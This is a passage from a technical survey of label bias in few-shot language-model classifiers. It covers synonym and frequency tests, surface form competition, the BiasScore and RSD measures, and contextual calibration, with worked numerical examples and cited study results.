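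That preference could still come from the label's meaning, so the next step is to swap in synonyms. The tester replaces "Film" with "Movie", or "Company" with "Firm", keeps the texts and the rest of the prompt the same, and compares how often the model predicts that class. If frequency matters, the more common synonym should win more predictions. The formula from Liu and colleagues even says by how much. If the two names suit the context equally well and $\lambda$ stays the same, the log-odds of the class should rise by

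$$\lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{unigram}}(w_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{unigram}}(w_{\text{old}})}$$

For a synonym ten times as common and a $\lambda$ of 0.3, this is 0.69, which doubles the odds.

A single swap is weak evidence, because no two words mean quite the same thing ("firm" is also an adjective). The test needs many pairs of words. If the model has common-token bias, it should predict the class more often under the more common word in most pairs. If the swaps change the predictions but the rarer word gets more predictions in about half the pairs, the model's predictions depend on the label names but show no common-token bias.

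The frequencies should come from the model's own training text where possible. Pythia is a good choice because its training text is public. Google Ngrams counts words in printed books, so it may well overstate how common the word "book" is in the training text. The counts should be for the exact token the model has to produce, since "Book" and "book" are different tokens.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses such a crossed design. Its prompts describe a bag with, say, 17 red and 99 blue marbles and ask for the color of a marble drawn from it. The 165,000 prompts combine 55 pairs of colors, in both orders, with five templates and 300 sets of numbers. GPT-4o-mini often chose the color mentioned first, whatever the numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B often chose the one mentioned second.

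The effect of a word also depended on its position. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the first color when "white" came second, which could reflect a bias toward the first position or against "white". Averaging over positions can hide this, so it helps to look at the individual combinations too.

### Probability split among synonyms

A rare label name can also lose because the model spreads its probability over several ways of giving the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. In one example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous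 nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

The same can happen in a sentiment classifier. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.6 to all the ways of saying that a review is favorable and 0.4 to all the ways of saying that it is hostile. If "Positive" gets half of the 0.6, with "good" and "great" sharing the rest, and "Negative" gets 90% of the 0.4, the two labels score 0.30 and 0.36, so the classifier outputs Negative.

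Surface form competition resembles common-token bias in that both can lower a name's probability for reasons unrelated to the review, but their causes differ. Common-token bias depends on how common the name is, while surface form competition depends on how many good alternatives it has. Common-token bias can therefore raise the probability of a common name with many synonyms even as surface form competition lowers it.

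Adding up the probabilities of all the synonyms would remove the competition, but nobody can list them all. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simpler check. Let PMA be the total probability of the listed answers, $\hat y$ the most probable of them and $y_2$ the runner-up. Competition can't have changed the answer if

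$$1 - \mathrm{PMA} < P(\hat y \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would reach only 0.45. But if "Positive" has 0.30 and "Negative" has 0.20, the remaining 0.50 is more than enough to reverse the result.

Listing the answers in the prompt and adding one demonstration removes most of the leftover probability. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labeled the options with letters and asked for a letter as the answer, PMA came close to 100% in all six models. The DBPedia prompt also lists its labels, so surface form competition is probably not the main reason GPT-3 prefers "book". It can't be ruled out without a demonstration, however.

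How much harm the competition does is less clear. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that divides each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral string:

$$\arg\max_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For a question about why a bar closed, the neutral string is only the word "because". Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after the neutral string gave better results than the uncorrected probabilities on most of the researchers' datasets. But, as the researchers note, this division would also cancel any advantage common words start with, so the improvement doesn't show which problem it fixed.

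They also ran a more direct test on COPA, a dataset where a model chooses between two possible causes or effects. They reversed the questions so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which leaves no synonyms to compete. Averaged over their eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, accuracy was 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones. The correction reached 74.8% on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason uncorrected scoring does worse. These averages give that only weak support, although the reversed questions read less naturally, which may have lowered accuracy. Scoring the same sentence also removes any effect of word frequency, so this test can't separate the two causes either.

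### What different label names can repair

Good label names are single tokens of similar frequency with few obvious synonyms. If the model is instruction-tuned, the prompt should usually list them. These choices limit common-token bias, label length bias and surface form competition without extra computation per prediction. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), a paper on a 245-billion-parameter language model, reports that label frequency influenced the model's predictions, and it combined an expanded set of labels with a correction of the probabilities.

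A model can still prefer one label name over another that is similarly common, for other reasons. New names also don't change which label the demonstrations show most often or last, where a label stands in a list, or what vocabulary the texts use. Zhao and colleagues tried different prompt formats for film reviews, several with other label names. Some formats did better on average, but accuracy still varied widely with the choice of demonstrations in all of them.

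Replacing the names with letters can lower the accuracy of some base models. In experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, OPT 30B and the smaller of two GPT-3 base models were most accurate when the prompt didn't show the options, and did substantially worse when it did. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, needed the options in the prompt to do well. Each question had its own set of options, so the effect may be smaller for a fixed set of labels.

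Choosing names by their accuracy also requires labelled texts. If someone compares fifteen sets of names on a few dozen texts, the best set's score will be partly due to chance.

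## Measuring how biased a few-shot classifier is

To compare two models, or to find out how much bias a correction removes, researchers need a measure of total bias, whatever its causes. They mostly used accuracy, and if it rose after a correction, they inferred that bias had fallen. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, argue that accuracy is a poor guide to bias and propose reporting two other measures alongside it.

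### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose two classifiers each label 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The first labels 70 of each correctly. The second labels all 100 positive reviews correctly but only 40 of the negative ones, so it answers Positive 160 times out of 200. Both are 70% accurate.

With more classes, a model can do badly on one of them and still have high overall accuracy. Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, report that Llama-2-13B reached 88% accuracy on DBPedia but only 28% on the class "Nature". Nature is one of fourteen classes, so a perfect score on it would raise overall accuracy by only about five points.

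Changes in accuracy also don't reliably show whether a correction has reduced bias. A correction can raise accuracy but leave most of the bias in place. It can also remove the bias and leave accuracy about the same, if it causes about as many errors on one class as it fixes on another.

### BiasScore and RSD

BiasScore measures how far a model's average label probabilities are from equal. Let $K$ be the number of labels and $X_\ell$ the held-out texts whose true label is $\ell$. The tester averages the model's probabilities within each true class, and then averages those class averages:

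$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|X_\ell|} \sum_{x \in X_\ell} P(y \mid x, C)$$

BiasScore is the total variation distance between this average and the uniform distribution, in other words the amount of probability one would have to move between labels to make them equal:

$$\mathrm{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \left| \bar p(y) - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

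Averaging the predicted probabilities within each class, and then across classes, keeps an uneven sample from looking like bias. Suppose a model assigns Positive a probability of 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones, and the sample has eight positive reviews and two negative. The plain average is 0.74, although the model treats the two classes alike. The average of the two class averages is 0.5, which correctly indicates no bias.

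Fei and colleagues had earlier measured bias as the distance between a model's average probabilities on content-free inputs and on random words. But their correction relies on the same kind of dummy input, so this measure can't show how much bias remains after it is applied. Reif and Schwartz therefore used real texts instead.

RSD, short for relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, depends only on the model's answers. With $\mathrm{acc}_\ell$ for the accuracy on texts of class $\ell$ and $\mathrm{acc}$ for the accuracy on the whole test set,

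$$\mathrm{RSD} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{acc}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} (\mathrm{acc}_\ell - \mathrm{acc})^2}$$

It is 0 when the model is equally accurate on every class. Here are six reviews with invented probabilities:

| True label | P(Positive) | Answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95 | Positive |
| Positive | 0.85 | Positive |
| Positive | 0.73 | Positive |
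| Negative | 0.64 | Positive (wrong) |
| Negative | 0.58 | Positive (wrong) |
| Negative | 0.30 | Negative |

The model gets 4 of 6 right. Its average probability of Positive is 0.843 on the positive reviews and 0.507 on the negative ones, and the average of those two numbers is 0.675. Negative gets the remaining 0.325, so

$$\mathrm{BiasScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.675 - 0.5| + |0.325 - 0.5|\right) = 0.175$$

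Accuracy is 1 on the positive reviews and 1/3 on the negative ones, each 1/3 away from the overall 2/3, so

$$\mathrm{RSD} = \frac{1/3}{2/3} = 0.5$$

The scores themselves separate the classes perfectly. Any threshold between 0.64 and 0.73 would get all six right and bring RSD down to 0.

RSD values aren't comparable between tasks with different numbers of labels. A classifier that gives every text the same label has an RSD of $\sqrt{K-1}$ when the $K$ classes are equally common, which is 1 for two classes and 3.6 for fourteen. Unequal class sizes also distort RSD. On a test set that is 90% positive, always answering Positive gives an RSD of 0.71 and always answering Negative gives 6.4, though the two classifiers are equally one-sided.

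RSD can also be high because some classes are harder than others. Suppose a model sorts two of four equally common classes perfectly and mixes up the other two half the time. It predicts each label 25% of the time, so it favors none of them, but its RSD is 0.33. The 28% on "Nature" could partly reflect difficulty too. This problem goes away with two equally common classes, because a model that makes more errors on one class than on the other must also predict the other class more often.

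### What 279 tasks showed

Reif and Schwartz used 279 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. The tasks include sentiment, topic, toxic language, textual entailment and multiple-choice questions, and each had up to 1,000 test examples. The ten models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B, all from 2023. Every prompt began with the task's instruction, followed by 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. They averaged results over three draws of demonstrations, except for Falcon 40B, which they tested with two draws and in fewer settings.

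Before any correction, all the Llama-2 models had an RSD of at least 0.6 with zero or two demonstrations, and the base versions were near 0.9. The other models followed similar trends. In a task with two equally common classes, an RSD of 0.9 is close to what a model would get by giving every text the same label. With eight demonstrations, RSD fell to about 0.4 in the better models. In a two-class task with 70% accuracy, an RSD of 0.4 still means 98% accuracy on one class and 42% on the other.

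Going from eight to sixteen demonstrations helped little, perhaps partly because the researchers left out any demonstrations that didn't fit within 1,024 tokens. On tasks with long texts, a prompt meant to have sixteen demonstrations could have had far fewer.

BiasScore went from as high as 0.25 without demonstrations to about 0.05 in the best setting. But instruction tuning moved the two measures in opposite directions. These are averages with eight demonstrations, from a part of the study that used five draws per task:

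| Model | RSD, base | RSD, instruction-tuned | BiasScore, base | BiasScore, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.077 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.088 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.064 | 0.085 |

RSD fell much more in Llama-2 than in Mistral. The Llama-2 chat models may have had an advantage because their tuning included a dataset that takes about a fifth of its examples from Super-NaturalInstructions.

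In most settings, models were less biased on the 18 tasks with interchangeable labels, such as the letters A to D, than on the full set of tasks, especially with few demonstrations. But instruction-tuned models with eight or more demonstrations were often *more* biased on these 18 tasks, so a strong association between the label names and the classes can't be the only source of the bias.

### How the two measures can disagree

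BiasScore depends on the size of the probabilities, while RSD depends only on which label the model predicts. A model that gives Positive a probability of 0.56 on every positive review and 0.52 on every negative one has a BiasScore of only 0.04, but it answers Positive every time, so its RSD is 1. A more confident model that gives Positive 0.99 on positive reviews and 0.35 on negative ones classifies every review correctly, so its RSD is 0, but its BiasScore is 0.17. Reif and Schwartz call this second pattern hidden bias, since it could still cause errors on harder texts.

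They interpret the instruction-tuning results to mean that the tuned models do better on most classes but have become more confident about some labels than others, and that some of that confidence may be misplaced.

A general rise in confidence could have much the same effect, though. Doubling every separation (the log-odds of Positive against Negative) in the six-review set turns a probability of 0.64 into 0.76 and one of 0.30 into 0.16. Every answer stays the same, and so does the RSD of 0.5, but BiasScore rises from 0.175 to 0.236. A higher BiasScore after instruction tuning may therefore reflect only greater confidence overall, rather than a stronger preference for one label.

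Small BiasScores are also hard to interpret because of noise. The study computed them from 32 texts per task, and since the formula takes absolute values, sampling error always counts as bias. If the probabilities within each of two classes had a standard deviation of 0.3, a model with no bias would score about 0.04 on average, not far below the Mistral base model's 0.064.

RSD is more useful than BiasScore for deciding whether the labels need correcting, because it reflects errors the model actually makes. BiasScore is helpful as a second measure, mainly as a warning when accuracy happens to look balanced across classes.

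### Uneven demonstrations

The study also tested majority-label bias on its 197 two-class tasks. The researchers used eight demonstrations and varied the split from four of each label to eight of one and none of the other. For each split, they drew two sets of demonstrations, with a different label in the majority in each. They ran the Llama-2 and Mistral models and averaged the results over tasks and sets.

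Reif and Schwartz conclude that uneven demonstrations matter little for most tasks unless the imbalance is severe. RSD, BiasScore and performance barely changed until one label had only one demonstration or none. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the imbalance than other models.

This looks very different from GPT-3, which strongly over-predicted the majority label with only four demonstrations. Some of the difference is probably real, because the models are newer and every prompt included an instruction, which also made Falcon-40B much more robust in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. The choice of tasks may also contribute, since Zhao and colleagues showed the effect on a few datasets, whereas an average over 197 tasks can include many where the demonstrations' labels hardly matter.

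But the averaging could also hide a good deal of majority-label bias, because neither measure records which label the model favors. In a two-class task, BiasScore is just the distance of the average probability of Positive from 0.5. Suppose this average is off by $b$ with balanced demonstrations, and an uneven set moves it by $d$ towards its own majority. Averaging the two sets gives

$$\frac{|b + d| + |b - d|}{2} = \max(|b|, |d|)$$

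For example, a model that leans towards Positive by 0.15 and moves by 0.10 with the majority will score 0.25 with mostly positive demonstrations and 0.05 with mostly negative ones. The average is 0.15, exactly what it was with balanced demonstrations. Only when the majority moves the model by more than its existing lean does the average start to rise. So a majority effect that grew steadily with the imbalance could produce the same pattern that the study found, flat at first and rising only at the extremes. (Tasks where the model has little lean to begin with would show the effect sooner, so the flat stretch does put some limit on its size.)

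Studies that track the direction do find an effect at milder imbalances. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) tested Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the larger study, and Pythia-6.9B on SST-2. As the number of positive demonstrations increased, accuracy rose on positive reviews and fell on negative ones.

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet medical images to classify, with labelled images as demonstrations. The share of images the models called positive rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations. Claude's results cover only skin lesions, because it declined to answer too often on chest X-rays. These models are much stronger than Llama-2, but results on images may not apply to text.

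The effect can also be lopsided. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, with four demonstrations. They kept the 200 answers fixed and changed only the demonstrations. Human annotators had accepted 56.5% of the answers:

| Demonstrations | Answers the model accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% |
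| 2 Yes, 2 No (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% |

A second dataset showed the same pattern, with a jump of about 20 points over the human rate for the mostly-Yes set and no jump for the mostly-No set. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leans towards Yes, so extra Yes demonstrations add to the lean while extra No demonstrations must first cancel it. This matches the arithmetic above, but the evidence for the lean is thin, because with balanced demonstrations the model accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did on this dataset. The study also used only one set of demonstrations for each uneven split, and the mostly-Yes set had a different mix of question types.

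Nobody seems to dispute that extreme label imbalance in the demonstrations has an effect. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) rearranged the options in five multiple-choice demonstrations so that the right answer always had the same letter. This changed the scores of smaller models considerably, and larger models were still affected.

The experiment on 197 tasks is good evidence that a mild label imbalance among the prompt's examples doesn't usually ruin a classifier of this generation, but weak evidence that majority-label bias has gone. A tester who wants to know whether the bias remains should report each label's average probability or share of predictions, separately for each choice of majority label.

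### How much depends on the draw

Even with the number of demonstrations fixed at eight, bias varied widely with which examples the prompt happened to contain. Reif and Schwartz drew five sets for every task and looked up, in hindsight, the least and most biased set for each. The table averages those over all tasks. Its last two columns give F1 for an average set and for the set with the lowest BiasScore:

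| Model | RSD, least biased set | RSD, most biased set | F1, average | F1, lowest BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.470 | 0.457 |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.571 | 0.614 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.540 | 0.592 |
| Llama-2 13B, tuned | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.632 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.601 | 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.607 | 0.653 |

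The most biased set has about two and a half to four times the RSD of the least biased one, depending on the model. Instruction tuning made a smaller difference in all three pairs, so a comparison of two models on one prompt each could easily rank them in the wrong order. The gap is somewhat inflated by noise, since it is measured between the highest and lowest of only five draws.

Sets that produced more bias also produced worse classification. Performance had a correlation of −0.74 with RSD and −0.30 with BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz infer that poor classification is often caused by a prompt that makes the model more biased. That is plausible, but part of the −0.74 arises because RSD divides by accuracy. A 20-point accuracy gap between two equally common classes gives an RSD of 0.125 when overall accuracy is 80% and 0.167 when it is 60%. Rarely predicting one class also tends to lower F1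 directly.

The last column shows that BiasScore is an unreliable way to choose demonstrations. The demonstration sets with the lowest BiasScore did worse than an average set in the Llama-2 7B and Mistral base models, but clearly better in the tuned models. Perhaps a base model often gets a low BiasScore because its predictions are all uncertain.

RSD also requires the right answers and ignores whether a model changes its answer when someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question, as Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*. They propose measuring how much each option's probability varies across orders, which requires no labels. In their tests on three small models, one existing correction reduced the spread of per-option recall by 24% on average but nearly tripled the variation across orders. Changing the demonstrations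 in a prompt can likewise change the answers to many reviews while leaving RSD the same, so detecting those changes requires comparing the answers themselves.

### Later measurements

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured RSD in newer models, but on a different task. It tested 27 models without demonstrations on questions with several correct options, and computed RSD over the option letters. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both had an RSD of 0.06. Llama 3.1 405B had 0.45 and the 70B version only 0.10, so size alone didn't determine RSD.

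Seven small open models had RSDs from 1.06 to 1.59. The researchers chose these models' answers by applying a cutoff to the token probabilities, whereas the larger models reasoned before writing their answers, and this difference may account for much of the gap. Non-expert humans scored 1.46 on the same benchmark, as high as most of the small models, which is another reason not to attribute a high RSD there to label bias alone. The questions had several right answers and the prompts had no demonstrations, so we can't infer from the low RSD of o3 and GPT-4.1 whether newer models have improved on the 0.4 that the better 2023 models had with eight demonstrations.

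## Correcting with an empty input: contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction, contextual calibration, in the same paper that described the three biases. The method runs the prompt with a dummy input to get the label prior, then divides the label probabilities for each real input by that prior. It requires no labelled examples beyond the demonstrations and no model access beyond the probabilities of the label names.

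### The algorithm

1. Keep the prompt as it is, with the same demonstrations, order and format, and put a content-free input where the test input would go. Zhao and colleagues use three of these, "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string.
2. For each one, read off the probabilities of the label names and rescale them to sum to one.
3. Average the three results. This average, $\hat p_{\mathrm{cf}}$, is the estimated label prior.
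4. For each test input, divide the probability of every label by that label's entry in $\hat p_{\mathrm{cf}}$.
5. Answer with the label that has the largest quotient.

In matrix form, with $\hat p$ for the label probabilities of a test input, the corrected scores are

$$W\hat p + b, \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat p_{\mathrm{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0$$

Contextual calibration is a special case of an older technique that multiplies a classifier's outputs by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, both fitted on labelled data. Contextual calibration instead chooses $W$ so that the content-free input gets the same score for every label. People usually apply such corrections to logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, but OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only probabilities.

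The three extra runs are needed only once per prompt, no matter how many texts it is used to classify. But the estimated prior applies only to that prompt, so a system that reshuffles its demonstrations for every input has to estimate the prior again each time, which takes four runs per input instead of one.

A simple model of the bias shows when the division works. Suppose the model's probabilities are a product of two factors:

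$$P_M(y \mid x, C) \propto \pi_C(y)\, L(x, y)$$

$\pi_C(y)$ is the bias toward label $y$ that comes from the prompt and the label names, and $L(x,y)$ is how well the text $x$ fits that label. If "N/A" fits all labels equally well, its label probabilities are proportional to $\pi_C(y)$, and dividing the probabilities for $x$ by them leaves scores proportional to $L(x,y)$. The method therefore assumes that the bias multiplies every input's label probabilities by the same factors and that the dummy input favors no label.

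The division also removes any legitimate preference for a common class. Someone who knows the real class frequencies can restore that preference by multiplying them in after step 4.

### The six reviews again

For the prompt with two film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of Positive. Suppose the six invented reviews used earlier to illustrate BiasScore and RSD came from a prompt with the same prior. Each probability of Positive is then divided by 0.618 and each probability of Negative by 0.382:

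| True label | P(Positive) | Positive score | Negative score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95 | 1.54 | 0.13 | Positive |
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.39 | Positive |
| Positive | 0.73 | 1.18 | 0.71 | Positive |
| Negative | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.94 | Positive (wrong) |
| Negative | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.10 | Negative |
| Negative | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.83 | Negative |

Calibrating with the dummy input raises the threshold for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618. The review at 0.58 is now classified correctly, so accuracy rises from 4/6 to 5/6, and RSD falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The review at 0.64 is still misclassified, because the best threshold for this set lies between 0.64 and 0.73. Without labelled reviews, we could not tell that the threshold needed to rise further.

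### Dividing or subtracting

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the prior instead of dividing by it, setting $W$ to the identity matrix and $b$ to $-\hat p_{\mathrm{cf}}$. Subtraction gave higher accuracy than division when the model generated free text, but did worse for classification.

Division and subtraction give the same predictions when there are two labels whose probabilities sum to one. Subtracting gives $p - 0.618$ for Positive and $(1-p) - 0.382$ for Negative, so Positive wins when $p > 0.618$, the same threshold as with division. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) plot the two label scores against each other and describe division as rotating the boundary between the classes and subtraction as shifting it. This difference affects predictions only if the two scores can vary independently.

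With three or more labels, dividing by the prior and subtracting it can favor different labels. For example, the prior might be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the probabilities for a text 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18. Division gives scores of 1.20, 0.33 and 1.80, so the third label wins. Subtraction gives 0.12, −0.20 and 0.08, so the first label wins. Division measures the increase relative to the prior, so the same absolute increase raises the score more when the prior is low.

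This probably explains why division does worse for free text, where the candidates are all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gets a score of 10, while a sensible answer that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 gets only 4. For free text, the researchers corrected only the first token of the answer, since it nearly determined the rest. They also adapted the dummy input to the task, using "N/A was born in" for a question about a birthplace.

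### Results on GPT-3

The main experiment used one fixed prompt format per dataset and five random draws of demonstrations, whose labels the researchers did not balance. These are the mean accuracies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before and after correction:

| Dataset (classes) | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4) | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
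| TREC (6) | 47.4 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 75.7 | 60.2 → 69.7 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| CB (3) | 30.4 → 48.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 45.2 → 60.7 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
| RTE (2) | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| SST-2 (2) | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| DBPedia (14) | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |

The task in TREC is to classify questions by the type of answer they need, and the task in CB and RTE is to decide whether one passage implies another. The average gain over the 24 settings is 9.6 points. It is largest without demonstrations, at 16.6 points, and smallest with eight, at 5.9 points.

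The abstract of *Calibrate Before Use* reports improvements of up to 30.0 points, which is the gain on AGNews without demonstrations, but the paper's results include larger gains. On DBPedia, the large model gained 37.7 points without demonstrations, and the 2.7B model gained 35.7 with one demonstration (from 25.9% to 61.6%). The older GPT-2 gained more than 30 points in two settings, including 35.9 on DBPedia with one demonstration.

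The correction had little room to improve accuracy on SST-2, where the large model already scored above 93% with just one demonstration. It also did almost nothing on RTE, even though accuracy there was only about 60%. Changing the weights of the labels can't help much when the scores barely separate the classes, so low accuracy alone is no reason to expect an improvement.

The correction also usually made accuracy depend less on which demonstrations were drawn. With four demonstrations on AGNews, the standard deviation across draws fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. In some cases it rose, such as from 4.0 to 6.5 on TREC with eight demonstrations. Across fifteen prompt formats on SST-2, the correction raised both the average and the worst accuracy.

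Zhao and colleagues say that accuracy fell on four datasets when they went from no demonstrations to one, and that calibration removed the fall on three of them. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their 2.7B results, where calibration removed the fall only on DBPedia. It reduced the fall from 11.7 points to 3.6 on AGNews and from 6.7 to 2.0 on TREC, and increased it on CB.

The correction can also lower accuracy. On CB without demonstrations, it reduced GPT-2's accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. CB has only 56 test examples, so small differences on it are weak evidence, but this drop is about fifteen answers. GPT-2 also lost 6 points on DBPedia without demonstrations, though it gained in most other settings.

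### How good the estimate is

Comparing contextual calibration with the best possible diagonal $W$ separates the quality of the estimated weights from the limits of the correction's form. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison on AGNews with the 175B model, using the labelled validation set to find the best $W$. Contextual calibration came close to this "oracle" without using any labels. The comparison covers only AGNews, where the method works unusually well, so it doesn't show that an empty input is a good guide on other datasets.

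They also compared different content-free inputs, on SST-2 with one demonstration and on AGNews with none:

| Content-free input | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random letters and digits | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "[MASK]" | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
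| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| None (uncorrected) | 66.5 | 48.5 |

Every input beat the uncorrected model on both datasets, but scores varied with the input by about ten points on SST-2 and nine on AGNews. "abc" was better than "N/A" on SST-2 but the worst of all on AGNews. Without labelled examples, we can't know in advance which input will suit a task.

On SST-2, averaging over three inputs beat using any one of them alone by at least 4.5 points. With two labels, the averaged threshold always lies between the lowest and highest of the three, so the single inputs probably miss the best threshold in different directions on different prompts, and some of the errors cancel. The researchers chose these three inputs because they did best on AGNews, then used them for every other dataset.

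### When "N/A" is not neutral

Averaging doesn't help with an error that all the dummy inputs share. Fei and colleagues found such an error in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three sentiment datasets. After they calibrated with "N/A", the model's predictions leaned slightly towards Positive. This bias grew with a longer string of "N/A"s and didn't appear with the same number of random English words.

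If the corrected predictions lean towards Positive, the estimated prior for Positive was too low, so "N/A" must have scored as somewhat negative. That makes sense for a string that usually marks something missing or unavailable. Suppose a truly neutral text would get 0.60 for Positive under some prompt and "N/A" gets 0.55. The threshold is then 0.55, and hostile reviews that score between 0.55 and 0.60 are classified as Positive. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's overall results across the 24 datasets in the study.

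The error can be much larger in tasks with two texts. In QNLI, the model gets a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer, which counts as "entailment". Replacing both with "N/A" makes the prompt content-free but also makes the two texts identical. Zhou and colleagues found that the model tends to treat identical texts as entailing each other. They expect the same problem in other tasks that compare texts, such as paraphrase detection.

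For illustration, suppose a model has no bias at all on such a task but gives the pair of "N/A"s a probability of 0.85 for entailment. The correction raises the threshold for entailment from 0.5 to 0.85, and a classifier that needed no correction starts rejecting pairs it had rightly accepted at 0.8. (A figure caption in *Batch Calibration* describes the resulting lean as one towards entailment, but dividing by a prior that is too high for a label should push predictions away from it.)

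On QNLI, with one demonstration per class, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.20% to 56.86%, not far above chance, but raised that of the larger PaLM 2-L from 64.68% to 69.71%. Average accuracy over all thirteen tasks in the study also fell for the smaller model and rose for the larger one. Whether two "N/A" fields ruin the estimate therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

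Results from other groups are similarly mixed. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found in *RBCorr* that contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B by 11.7 points on SNLI, another entailment task. On four-option exam questions, it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points and made the answers more one-sided. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, contextual calibration repaired only 16 of 45 conditions in which a model gave nearly every input the same label.

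When the classes are about equally common, one can spot a bad estimate without labelled data by counting how often the classifier gives each label before and after the correction. If the counts become less even, the dummy input was probably not neutral.

### Labels of several tokens

The obvious way to extend the method to label names of several tokens is to calibrate the probability of the whole name instead of its first token, but whole-name probabilities put long names at a disadvantage, which is called label length bias. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense used uncorrected whole-name probabilities on a dataset of Yahoo questions, Llama 3.1 8B heavily over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports".

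A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that a name with $n$ tokens gets the score

$$P^{\mathrm{norm}}(y \mid x, C) = \sqrt[n]{P(y \mid x, C)}$$

This normalization removes the penalty for length but favors names whose later tokens are easy to predict. After "Business &", the word "Finance" is nearly certain. Suppose that, for a question about football, the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.99, and the single token "Sports" has a probability of 0.10. The geometric mean for "Business & Finance" is about 0.21, so it scores higher than "Sports" even though its first token was only a tenth as likely. In the Yahoo experiment, the model over-predicted "Business & Finance" after this normalization.

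Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore combine the two steps in a method they call normalized contextual calibration, or NCC. It divides the normalized probability by the same quantity for a content-free input $x_\varnothing$:

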